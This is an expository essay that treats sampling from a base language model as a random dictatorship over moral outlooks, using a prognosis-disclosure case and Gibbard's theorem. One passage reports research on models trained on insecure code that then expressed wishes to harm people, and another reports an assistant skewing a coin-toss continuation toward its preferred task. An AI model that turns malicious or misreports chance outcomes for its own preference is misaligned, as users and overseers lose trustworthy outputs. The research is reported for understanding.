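# Sampling from a language model as a random dictatorship over moral outlooks

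## Many authors in one model, and what social choice theory studies

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing words at random according to those probabilities. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing by people who disagree with one another, often about right and wrong. If someone asks the model the same moral question a hundred times, the answers may differ, in proportions that roughly match how the writers divide. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' differing preferences into a decision, includes a similar rule called random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member by lot and does whatever that member wants most. The comparison matters because people increasingly ask models moral questions, and it is unclear whether training on many people's moral views produces one combined ethic or many separate ones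 that appear one at a time.

### From tokens to authors

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that are usually a word or part of a word. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines the model formally as a conditional distribution and no more: given the tokens so far, x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, xᵢ. To produce text, a program draws one token by those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product:

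p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose the token "tell" has probability 0.5 after "The doctor should", and the token "her" has probability 0.6 after "The doctor should tell". Then "The doctor should" is followed by "tell her" 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the time. The program makes a new random draw for each token, so two runs from the same opening can differ from the first word and end in opposite advice.

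The first phase of training, pre-training, consists entirely of practice at this prediction. Developers give the model the beginning of a book, a news article or a web forum thread, and adjust its internal numbers so that the real continuation becomes more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "base model" for a model that has had only this training. The assistants most people use have been trained further, with developers reinforcing the replies they like, which complicates the picture a good deal. A base model is trained only to predict what the author wrote next, so it matters who the author is. The paper points out that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and character traits. A hospice nurse and a son who hid his mother's diagnosis from her might begin a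 post with the same sentence and end it very differently.

They would differ because they hold different moral outlooks. A moral outlook is a person's settled way of judging and ranking actions. Nobody edits the training text to make these outlooks agree. Andreas notes that web text as a whole is not coherent, even though most individual documents are.

People disagree about whether a doctor should tell a patient how badly her illness is likely to go. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of patients, relatives, physicians and shoppers in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Nine in ten wanted the patient to learn her diagnosis, but far fewer favoured disclosing a poor prognosis. Disclosure had the support of 36.3% of the patient group (which, from the study's head-count, seems to include the relatives), 25.3% of the public and 6.7% of the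 physicians. In the patient group, 43% also thought that a physician should withhold information when a relative asks for that, while 51.5% thought the opposite. The wording of the question evidently matters, since 94% of the physicians favoured telling a patient that her treatment had failed, which is nearly the same news as a poor prognosis.

Kıraç Utku and Şengür (2025), in *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives’ Point of View*, surveyed 100 people caring for a terminally ill relative in an Istanbul hospital. Of these, 67 did not want the patient to learn that the decline was irreversible, yet 71 would want to know in the patient's place, so at least 38 gave both answers. In interviews with ten of the caregivers, one feared that the patient would collapse, another expected the doctor to inform the family, after which "we will decide how and when to inform the patient",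 and a third thought that people should know so that they can say goodbye properly. People argue for all of these positions in memoirs, sermons, textbooks and forum posts, and a large enough collection of text will contain them all.

Andreas models such a collection with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some contributors believe a set of propositions A, others believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. The committee has equal numbers of each type, and every article has a single author who writes only what he or she believes. Two articles picked at random may well contradict each other. In statistical terms the encyclopedia is a draw from a mixture, the probability distribution that results from choosing a source with fixed weights and then drawing from that source. For authors a with weights wₐ, the probability of a text x is

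p(x) = Σₐ wₐ · p(x | a)

Here wₐ is the probability of drawing author a, and p(x | a) is the probability that author a, once drawn, writes x. The weights add up to 1. In the encyclopedia each type of author has weight one third. If a believer in A writes a certain article with probability 0.03, a believer in both sets with probability 0.003, and a believer in B never, then its probability in the encyclopedia is (0.03 + 0.003 + 0) / 3 = 0.011. In real training text an author's weight is roughly the share of the text that author wrote, so prolific writers count for more.

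One can also group the sum by outlook. Let wₒ be the total weight of all the authors who hold outlook o. Then

p(x) = Σₒ wₒ · p(x | o)

where p(x | o) is the weighted average of what those authors would write. No probability changes. Millions of authors shrink to a handful of outlooks, provided that each author holds just one, and the 38 or more Turkish caregivers are a reminder that a single outlook may need room for one answer about one's mother and another about oneself.

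A base model is trained only on the texts, without the mixture weights or a list of authors, and training pushes its distribution towards p(x). Andreas describes the result as a smoothed version of the distribution from which the texts came. Drawing a text from a mixture amounts to drawing an author, even though no step of the procedure names one. Andreas adds that where the authors' beliefs are incompatible, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have any belief about a given proposition. Beliefs belong to the particular author whose text the model is continuing. This seems to hold for ethics as much as for facts. Andreas concedes that this account is an idealisation. Some training text comes from automated processes and has no ordinary author, and the models of 2022 sometimes contradicted themselves within a single paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with their tracking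 one author consistently.

### Alternatives, profiles and dictators

Social choice theorists also start with people who disagree, and look for ways to reach one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgements, levels of welfare) into collective outputs. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in 18th-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1951.

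Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third prefers y to z to x, and the remaining third prefers z to x to y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of building a collective ranking from individual ones satisfies five conditions that each look reasonable. According to the Stanford entry, this result also applies to conflicting rankings of values, so theorists can use the same tools outside elections.

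Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have recently applied social choice theory to a related problem. In a common method of further training, human raters compare pairs of a model's replies, and developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons and train the model to produce replies that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the raters really disagree, fitting one score to all of them is a way of aggregating preferences as well as a statistical estimate, and that it fixes the trade-offs between values without making clear how. This training happens after pre-training, but with a base model the question of aggregation arises earlier, before any rater has compared replies.

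In social choice theory, a group must choose exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive options, called alternatives. Each member ranks the alternatives from best to worst, and the list of everyone's rankings is called the profile. A decision rule is a function that assigns a decision to every possible profile, including profiles the actual group would never submit.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the idea to rules that use chance. A decision scheme turns each profile into a lottery, which assigns each alternative a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The winner is then drawn according to those probabilities. Voting without chance is the special case in which one alternative gets probability 1. Gibbard's voters submit only rankings without ties, so their ballots don't show how much better they think one alternative is than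 the next.

*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) gives a simple reason to use chance in collective decisions. If two people must choose between two alternatives and each wants a different one, any rule that picks a winner without chance must favour one person or one alternative, while a coin toss treats both people and both alternatives equally. With more voters, the group can draw one ballot at random and adopt the alternative at the top of it. This is called random dictatorship, and Gibbard proved that it is hard to improve on without giving voters a reason to lie.

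"Dictator" is a technical term here, and milder than it sounds. A voter k is dictator for a decision scheme if, for every profile and every pair of alternatives x and y, the scheme gives y probability 0 whenever k ranks x above y. Since k ranks every alternative except her first choice below some other, her first choice gets probability 1 whatever the others submit. This must hold for every profile. A voter who gets her way because most people agree with her is not a dictator, since she would lose on some other profile. With the hat, nobody is a dictator before the draw, because any ballot may stay in the hat. After the draw, the other ballots have no effect on the outcome.

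### A grim prognosis

A woman has an illness that will probably kill her within months, and her doctor fears that hearing this may crush her. The doctor can tell her everything unasked (T), withhold the prognosis (W), let her family decide (F), or ask her how much she wants to know and tell her that much (S).

S has support in actual medical practice. The review *How to Effectively Communicate Dismal Diagnoses in Dermatology and Venereology* covers the SPIKES method, a six-step routine for breaking bad news that five oncologists from Canada and the United States published in 2000, and gives its main idea as "Before you tell, ask". *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), an American study in the medical journal JAMA, gives similar advice. It found that Korean-American and Mexican-American subjects were more likely to favour decisions by the family, while most African-American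 and European-American subjects favoured the patient's own autonomy. It recommended that physicians ask patients whether they want to receive the information and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their families.

The example has three moral outlooks. The table gives each outlook's weight in the mixture and the value a person with that outlook puts on each alternative, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and do not come from the surveys in Jeddah or Istanbul.

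| Outlook | Weight | T: tell her everything, unasked | W: withhold it | F: let the family decide | S: ask how much she wants to know, and tell her that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-first | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Comfort-first | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Family-first | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |

The rows give the profile of rankings. From best to worst, a truth-first person ranks the alternatives T, S, F, W; a comfort-first person ranks them W, S, F, T; and a family-first person ranks them F, S, W, T. Everyone ranks S second.

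The values contain more information than Gibbard's ballots, which would only rank the options and so wouldn't show that a truth-first person gives up only 0.2 by settling for S instead of T. Comparing numbers between rows also requires assuming that a step of 0.2 means as much to a truth-first person as to a family-first one. Arrow held that such comparisons between people are meaningless. The economist Amartya Sen replied that anyone who wants to rank outcomes by how good they are for a society may have to make them.

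Suppose a base model is given this case, its training text divides in these proportions, and every author recommends his or her own first choice. By the mixture formula, the probability of T is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.40. The probabilities of W, F and S are 0.35, 0.25 and 0. In 100 samples, we should expect about 40 recommendations to tell the woman everything, 35 to keep it from her and 25 to leave it to her family.

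Brandt remarks that the probabilities in a lottery can also be read as shares of something divisible, such as time. On that reading, the hundred answers look like a fair division among the outlooks. But the woman needs one answer about her prognosis, and each draw gives her the answer a single outlook would have given if it were the only one. Nobody asks her how much she wants to know, though people of every outlook would have accepted that as their second choice. When the model answers T in 40 of 100 samples and W in 35, has it combined the outlooks, or only used one of them each time?

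## How drawing text from a mixture amounts to drawing one author

When a program samples a text from a language model, each possible text has the same probability as if one author had been drawn from the mixture before the first word and had written to the end. This is true even though the program draws only tokens and each draw averages over all the authors, which sounds more like combining their outlooks than using one of them.

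### Why the two lotteries are the same

Call the text so far t, and write p(t) for the probability that a text from the mixture begins with t. The probability that the next token is y equals the probability of the longer opening divided by the probability of the shorter one:

p(y | t) = p(ty) / p(t)

Here ty is t with y added at the end. An author a produces ty by writing t and then y, so the mixture formula gives

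p(ty) = Σₐ wₐ · p(t | a) · p(y | t, a)

Dividing by p(t) turns this into

p(y | t) = Σₐ wₐ(t) · p(y | t, a), where wₐ(t) = wₐ · p(t | a) / p(t)

The next token's probability is therefore a weighted average of the authors' predictions, a method statisticians call linear pooling. Each weight wₐ(t) is the probability that a is the author, given the text so far. It comes from updating the original weight wₐ on that text using Bayes' rule. Before the first token, wₐ(t) equals wₐ.

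To get the probability of a whole text, multiply the ratios for its tokens:

p(x₁) · p(x₁x₂) / p(x₁) · p(x₁x₂x₃) / p(x₁x₂) · …

Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete text, which by the mixture formula is Σₐ wₐ · p(x | a). Drawing author a with probability wₐ and then having a write the entire text would produce x with the same probability. Since this holds for every possible text, the two procedures give the same distribution over texts, and a reader who has only the output cannot tell which one produced it.

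Sampling from a model is equivalent to drawing one author only if the model's probabilities equal the mixture's, which is only roughly true of real models. The program must also sample from those probabilities unaltered, but developers often sharpen them first. The prompt is also part of t, so the wording of a question shifts the mixture's weights before the answer begins.

### How one sentence shifts the weights

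Suppose an answer to the prognosis question opens with "She has a right to know how long she has left." Suppose also that truth-first authors write this sentence at this point with probability 0.02, and the other two kinds of author with probability 0.002. Treating each outlook as one author, and the sentence as one long token, the update goes like this:

| Outlook | Weight before | Probability of the sentence | Product | Weight after |
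|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-first | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 | 0.87 |
| Comfort-first | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.08 |
| Family-first | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

The products sum to 0.0092, which is the probability of the sentence under the whole mixture. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The comfort-first weight doesn't fall to zero because a comfort-first author might well grant the woman's right and then argue that nobody should press it on her. If every author recommends his or her first choice, the answer now ends in T with probability 0.87, in W with 0.08 and in F with 0.05. A second sentence that favours truth-first authors just as strongly would raise their weight to 0.985.

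The cancellation can be checked in this example. The model produces the sentence with probability 0.0092 and then recommends T with probability 0.87, so it does both with probability about 0.008. The probability of drawing a truth-first author who then writes the sentence and recommends T is 0.40 × 0.02 × 1, which is also 0.008.

Truth-first authors gain nothing overall from this, because their weight falls from 0.40 to about 0.396 in the 99.08% of answers that begin some other way. Their average weight over all openings is still 0.40. The weights can therefore become extreme within a single text without changing the odds of the lottery as a whole.

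Drawing from the mixture amounts to drawing one author only if the weights are updated as the text grows. If a program ignored the text so far and drew a fresh outlook for every sentence at the original odds of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a three-sentence answer would keep to one outlook only about 12% of the time (0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³). With updated weights, the program can safely draw a fresh author at every token, because once the text points clearly to one author, the new draw nearly always lands on the same one.

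How quickly the weights settle depends on how differently the authors write. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, using coins in place of authors. They generated long sequences of heads and tails, each by repeatedly tossing one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on these sequences without giving them any information about the coins.

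Three coins land heads a quarter, half and three quarters of the time, and each starts with a weight of a third. After one head, the weights become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the predicted chance of another head rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If the coin being tossed is the fair one, this prediction is worse than the first, and it takes more tosses to correct it. The trained networks' errors closely followed the calculated curve, including this early worsening. With a very large bag of coins, each doubling of the number of tosses halves the uncertainty that further tosses could remove.

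They contrast this slow sorting with sources that can be told apart at once, such as one text about Mr. Wonka and another about Mr. Dursley. Moral outlooks are probably more like the coins, which take many flips to tell apart. A truth-first and a comfort-first physician use the same medical vocabulary, and each could spend a page on the same account of the illness before writing anything the other would not. Until then, the model's next-token probabilities are not specific to either physician.

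### The encyclopedia as an experiment

In 2022 Andreas turned the imaginary encyclopedia into an experiment, using 10,000 documents of ten statements each from the encyclopedia's three types of author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on them, with 512 units and an older design than the transformer. Markers showed where each document began and ended, but not who had written it.

Of the documents sampled from the trained network, 31% fitted a believer in A, 33% fitted a believer in B, and 36% fitted only someone who believed both sets. These shares are close to the original one-third for each type of author, so the network had reproduced the lottery over authors.

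A linear classifier also identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a document, with 98% accuracy. This may be the highest accuracy possible. Suppose A and B are equally large and share no statements, and each statement is one token. An author who believes both sets will then write five statements in a row from A by chance one time in 32, and five from B equally often. These cases make up 1/48 of all documents, and even the best possible classifier would get them wrong, so its accuracy would be 97.9%.

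Andreas could also choose the type of author directly. Setting the network's starting state to the average of the states that A-believers' articles had produced made it generate A-type statements 89% of the time. The rest of its output was the kind that people who believe both sets write.

Each document the network generated was coherent because the statements in each training document came from one person, so the first few were good evidence about the rest. The training documents were not connected to one another, so training did not teach the network to make its hundredth sample agree with its first.

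Andreas concedes that real writers don't list random facts. His paper also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues that is closer to ordinary text. They trained a one-layer recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. Reviewers contradict one another about nearly everything, but each review mostly takes a single view. One unit in the trained network predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest value made the network write praise, and fixing it at its lowest made it write complaints. An opinion of a product is much simpler than a moral outlook, but the data have the same structure.

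### Real models and their characters

The first condition of the equivalence, that the model's probabilities match the mixture's, can be measured. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models take the place of a human speaker in conversations with another person or a chatbot. They sampled eight continuations for each conversation and compared the whole set with what people had written. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three large collections. The same models scored much lower after training as assistants. The mixture therefore seems a good description of a base model for one turn of conversation.

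The paper also describes the draw as picking a speaker who fits the context, then having that speaker produce the utterance. Two runs from the same short description of a person will therefore often give that person incompatible traits. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error, because a short description fits many people and each run has drawn a different one. To make the second run agree with the first, an experimenter has to add the traits from the first run to the prompt.

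*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar point with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without storing an object, and when the human gives up, it names some object that fits them all. If the human regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which a player who had chosen an object could not do. The paper notes that the chatbot can avoid this by writing its object in a note hidden from the human. On this account, characters work the same way, in that the conversation so far leaves a range of characters open and each further line narrows it.

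In the prognosis example, the odds of T therefore depend on where the regeneration starts. Regenerating the entire answer draws again at the original odds, and T comes up 40 times in 100. Regenerating only what follows the sentence about the woman's right to know draws at the updated odds, and T comes up 87 times in 100.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, measured disagreement between samples. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. The sizes of the groups give an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the samples agree. A base model that split 40, 35 and 25 on the prognosis question would score 2.9. Leading assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06.

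That near-unanimity is partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers avoided ambiguous questions and matters of taste, and they would have counted a model that always answered "it depends" as holding one position. Some models were far less consistent. When asked "Who are you? Describe yourself." 20 times, GPT-4.1 gave the same account each time, while a version further trained on insecure code gave five incompatible ones. Every model they tested had some training beyond prediction, so none of these figures measures a base model.

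The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, offers an explanation of why assistants are so much steadier. It holds that base models learn to simulate many personas, including people and the AI systems of science fiction. Later training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with that character. If so, later training largely replaces the base model's random draw of an author with a fixed role.

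Some of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. These models went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that malicious characters are more likely than honest and competent ones to slip security holes into a program unasked, so each training example shifts weight towards malice, much as the opening sentence above shifted weight towards truth-first authors. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become generally malicious, as one would expect if the code was no longer evidence of a bad character.

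They also compared an assistant with its base model. In the test, a coin toss decides between two tasks, one of which the assistant strongly prefers, and the message breaks off just before the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The test is narrow, but the result fits the idea that a base model has no preferences of its own, only those of whichever author it is continuing.

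Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. They describe views ranging from one in which the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask to one in which it is a neutral simulator with no more goals than the laws of physics. People usually take the second view of base models, and the mixture formula holds only if something close to it is true.

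A persona in their sense need not be the author of the text. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a base model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do this, the base model has to represent Linda, David and the storyteller, who may disapprove of David. In a story about a son who hides his mother's prognosis from her, the latent author is also the storyteller. The draw selects the storyteller's outlook, and the storyteller may include the son's reasons only for readers to reject.

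### Whether a text keeps one outlook to the end

To count lapses, one has to know what a single outlook permits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across everything a speaker writes. This definition requires consistent values but lets behaviour vary with the situation. A doctor who tells one patient everything and withholds details from another may have a single outlook, if the patients differ in ways that matter to the doctor.

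The main way of testing base models for this is to have one write a person's life story and then answer questions as that person. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 such stories. They then put a story before questions from national surveys of American adults, which the model answered one at a time with its earlier answers in the context. Like the opening sentence, but on a much larger scale, the story shifts the mixture's weight, moving nearly all of it onto authors who could have written that story.

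The test of whether the answers belonged together was Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently respondents answer related questions, which reaches 1 when the answers are perfectly consistent. Over three surveys, the Llama-3 model given life stories scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.74, against 0.78, 0.64 and 0.83 for real respondents. But replacing the story with a few lines of biography gave scores almost as high, so much of the consistency may come from the earlier answers.

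Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, later reused the original Llama-written stories for two of the same surveys and found a much lower alpha, about 0.35 for both. Their figures for real people match the earlier ones, so the questions were probably the same, and the difference probably comes from the models that gave the answers or the way they were asked. Neither result is strong evidence on its own.

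They also checked the stories for internal contradictions. A language model acting as judge found at least one in 63% of the Llama stories, with an average of 0.96 per story. It found at least one in 18% of the stories that a different model had written from a real person's social media posts, and in 4% of the profiles that people had written. Text drawn from an exact mixture would contain contradictions as often as its authors' own writing does, so the gap between 63% and 4% roughly measures how far the base model fell short of an exact mixture.

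The measure is rough, because the judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time and some of what it flagged is not really a change of author. For example, it flagged a narrator who remembers *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* as films from about the same time, a mistake a real person could make. The contradictions in the paper's examples also concern biography, not morals.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, where they generated longer stories, averaging 2,500 tokens, as answers to a series of interview questions. For example, a narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state. Sometimes the interview turned into computer code or a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. They had a second model check every answer and sampled again whenever it found a factual contradiction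 or text that didn't belong.

Filtering the stories with this check reduced the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans on a survey of how members of each party think the other side sees them. Longer stories also improved the match, over a range from about 600 to 2,100 words, as one would expect if each additional page is more evidence about the author.

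Some of their questions come close to moral judgement, since they asked how moral, intelligent or hard-working the members of each party are. Among real respondents, the two parties' ratings of Democrats differed by 1.63 points. A base model given only a list of demographic facts produced a gap of 0.05, and the same model given a life story produced a gap of 1.02. So a long enough text seems to keep a base model to one person's way of judging others, though only partly and with help from a filter.

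A direct test would have a base model write a few hundred long answers to a case like the prognosis example and count how many change their recommendation partway through. Nobody seems to have published one. Most of the figures above come from models released by early 2025, and newer base models may be more consistent.

Characters can also fade over a long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned personas to seven leading models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models held to their personas less and less, especially in task-focused conversations, and their replies came to resemble those of the same models with no persona. An exact mixture would not behave like this, because the text an author writes raises that author's weight on average. The more likely cause is a pull toward the assistant character that later training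 instilled.

Marks and colleagues report an odder lapse within a single reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning, began its answer with "No", then apologised and confirmed the sum again. They suspect that the network modelled the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as a character who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and as one who knows the answer. They compare it to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions.

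Lapses of this kind are easy to miss if one scores a text as a whole. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) gives the example of two essays by someone who is meant to be neither extrovert nor introvert. In one, the writer describes an even, unremarkable day. In the other, the writer is thrilled to be among friends, suddenly wants to be alone, then goes out again and half regrets it. The two essays are equally neutral on average. An answer about the dying woman could likewise insist on full disclosure in one paragraph and on silence in the next. Its average score might match that of a compromise such as S, although nobody in the example would have written the answer and it never suggests that the doctor ask her anything.

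## Gibbard's random dictatorship and what he proved about it

Sampling from a base model that matched its mixture exactly would give the same lottery as drawing one ballot from a hat. Gibbard came to this method while studying how voters can gain by lying about their preferences. In 1973 he proved, as Mark Satterthwaite did independently, that every method of picking one winner from ranked ballots without chance has at least one of three defects: someone can gain by submitting a false ranking, one voter always gets their way, or no more than two alternatives can ever win. In the 1977 paper he worked out how far methods that use chance can avoid these defects.

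In the prognosis example, a voter can gain by lying if the alternative with the most first-choice weight wins. Suppose each outlook has one voter, whose ballot counts by the outlook's weight. If everyone votes honestly, T (tell her everything) wins with 0.40. This is the worst result for the family-first voter, who values T at 0 and W (withhold it) at 0.3. If that voter puts W first instead of F (let the family decide), W wins with 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

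Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, gives several reasons to care about such lies. False ballots make it harder to see what people want. Proofs that a voting method has good properties usually assume honest ballots. When lying can help, voters also gain by finding out how others will vote, which is easier for some voters than for others.

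To define a gain when the outcome is a lottery, Gibbard assumes that each voter has a utility scale, a set of numbers like the values in the prognosis example, and judges a lottery by its expected utility. This is the sum of each alternative's value times its probability. A voter manipulates a scheme if a false ranking gets them a lottery with higher expected utility, on their true scale, than an honest ranking would. A scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can do this, whatever the other ballots, on any scale that fits the voter's true ranking. Covering every such scale is demanding, because a false ranking must not benefit either a voter who barely prefers T to S (ask her how much she wants to know) or one who would give up almost anything to get T.

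### Three strategy-proof schemes

Gibbard opens with three schemes that pass this test, and he introduces them as unattractive.

The simplest scheme is to draw one ballot from a hat. Only the first choice on the drawn ballot counts, so a voter gains nothing by naming anything but their true favourite. If the family-first voter puts W first, the probability of W rises to 0.60 and the probability of F falls to zero, which lowers the voter's expected value from 0.355 to 0.18.

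The pair vote picks two alternatives at random and decides between them by majority. A false ballot can change the result only by swinging that vote towards the alternative the voter likes less. Four alternatives make six equally likely pairs. When the three outlooks vote, S beats each of the other three alternatives, F beats T and W, and W beats T, so S wins half the time, F a third and W a sixth.

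The last scheme uses a coin toss to choose between the ballot draw and the pair vote. A voter can't gain by lying in either one, so lying before the toss can't help.

| Scheme | T | W | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot draw | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pair vote | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

In this example every outlook has a higher expected value under the pair vote than under the ballot draw: 0.47 against 0.45 for truth-first, 0.65 against 0.45 for comfort-first, and 0.68 against 0.355 for family-first. But the pair vote does badly when people agree. If everyone ranked the alternatives T, S, F, W, it would adopt T only half the time, S a third of the time and F a sixth of the time.

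### The theorem

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme resembles these three. In his terms, a scheme is unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two alternatives, fixed in advance, can ever win. A dictatorship is unilateral, and so is a scheme that gives one voter their first choice with probability 0.7 and their second with probability 0.3. A majority vote between T and W that ignores F and S is duple.

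Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each either unilateral or duple. This is the same kind of mixture as in the formula for a language model's training text, with schemes in place of authors. The ballot draw is a mixture of three unilateral schemes with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the pair vote is a mixture of six duple schemes with weight 1/6 each.

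The converse does not hold for every mixture. A unilateral scheme that always adopted the ruling voter's last choice would give that voter a reason to lie, so the full theorem also requires each part of the mixture to be strategy-proof.

The proof uses the smallest possible change to a ballot, which is to switch two adjacent alternatives in one voter's ranking. Take the truth-first ballot T, S, F, W and switch S and F. In a strategy-proof scheme, this can't change the probability of T. If it raised that probability, a voter with this ranking who cared enormously about T and hardly at all about the rest would gain by submitting the switched ballot. If it lowered it, a voter who cared just as much about T but whose true ranking was T, F, S, W would gain by submitting T, S, F, W. The probability of W can't change either, since a voter who cared only about avoiding W would have the same kind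 of incentive to lie. So the switch can only move probability between S and F, and it can't move any from F to S, because then a voter who preferred S could make it more likely by ranking F higher.

These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. A series of switches can turn the honest ballot into any false one, with each switch moving an alternative above one the voter truly prefers. Any probability that a switch moves goes from the better alternative to the worse one, so the false ballot can't benefit the voter.

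The rest of the proof concerns how much probability a switch moves. Suppose the family-first voter, whose honest ranking is F, S, W, T, switches F and S. Under the ballot draw, this moves 0.25 from F to S, whatever the other ballots are. Under the pair vote, it moves nothing, because S already beats F by 0.75 to 0.25. Now suppose the voter instead keeps F on top and switches S and W. Under the ballot draw, this moves nothing, because the first choice is still F. Under the pair vote, W now beats S by 0.60 to 0.40, which moves a probability of 1/6 from S to W.

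The amount thus depends only on the voter's own ranking in the ballot draw, and only on how everyone ranks the two alternatives concerned in the pair vote. Gibbard proved that in any strategy-proof scheme the amount is a sum of two such terms. When voter k switches x and y, the probability moved is

γ(everyone's ranking of x against y) + δ(k's own ranking)

where γ and δ are functions that may differ from voter to voter and from pair to pair. The reason that other features of the ballots drop out is short. Suppose another voter switches a different pair, such as T and W, while the family-first voter is considering F and S. That other switch leaves the probability of S alone, whether or not the family-first voter has already made the change. The family-first voter's switch therefore has the same effect on S before and after it.

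Gibbard uses these terms to write the whole scheme as a sum of three parts. The first is the probability that each alternative keeps even when everyone ranks it last, which doesn't depend on the ballots. The second is a unilateral part for each voter, made from the smallest effect that the voter's switches have under any ballots the others might submit. The remainder depends only on comparisons within pairs of alternatives, and it splits into one duple scheme for each pair.

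### With efficiency, only dictators remain

Requiring ex post efficiency avoids the pair vote's problem with unanimous groups. A decision scheme is ex post efficient if it gives probability 0 to any alternative that everyone ranks below some other alternative. Gibbard's first corollary, which he credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, is that with at least three alternatives, any scheme that is both strategy-proof and ex post efficient is a probability mixture of dictatorships.

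By the main theorem, the scheme is a mixture of unilateral and duple parts. Suppose a duple part chooses only between W and F. When everyone prefers S to both, an efficient scheme must give W and F probability 0, but this part always gives them a total probability of 1, so it can't be in the mixture. The same argument rules out duple parts for every other pair, as long as there is a third alternative for everyone to prefer. With only two alternatives the argument doesn't apply, and an ordinary majority vote meets both requirements.

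The remaining parts are unilateral. Suppose one depends only on the truth-first voter's ballot, and this voter ranks S above F. If everyone else also ranks S above F, efficiency requires F to have probability 0. This part ignores the other ballots, so it gives F probability 0 whenever the truth-first voter ranks S above F. The same holds for any other pair, so only the truth-first voter's first choice can win, which makes that voter a dictator for this part.

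The dictators' weights are also fixed in advance, so a voter's weight can't rise because their first choice is moderate or fall because everyone else detests it. If the rule treats all voters alike, the weights must be equal, which leaves only the uniform random dictatorship. Gibbard's result also allows unequal weights, so it covers a mixture in which prolific writers count for more than occasional ones.

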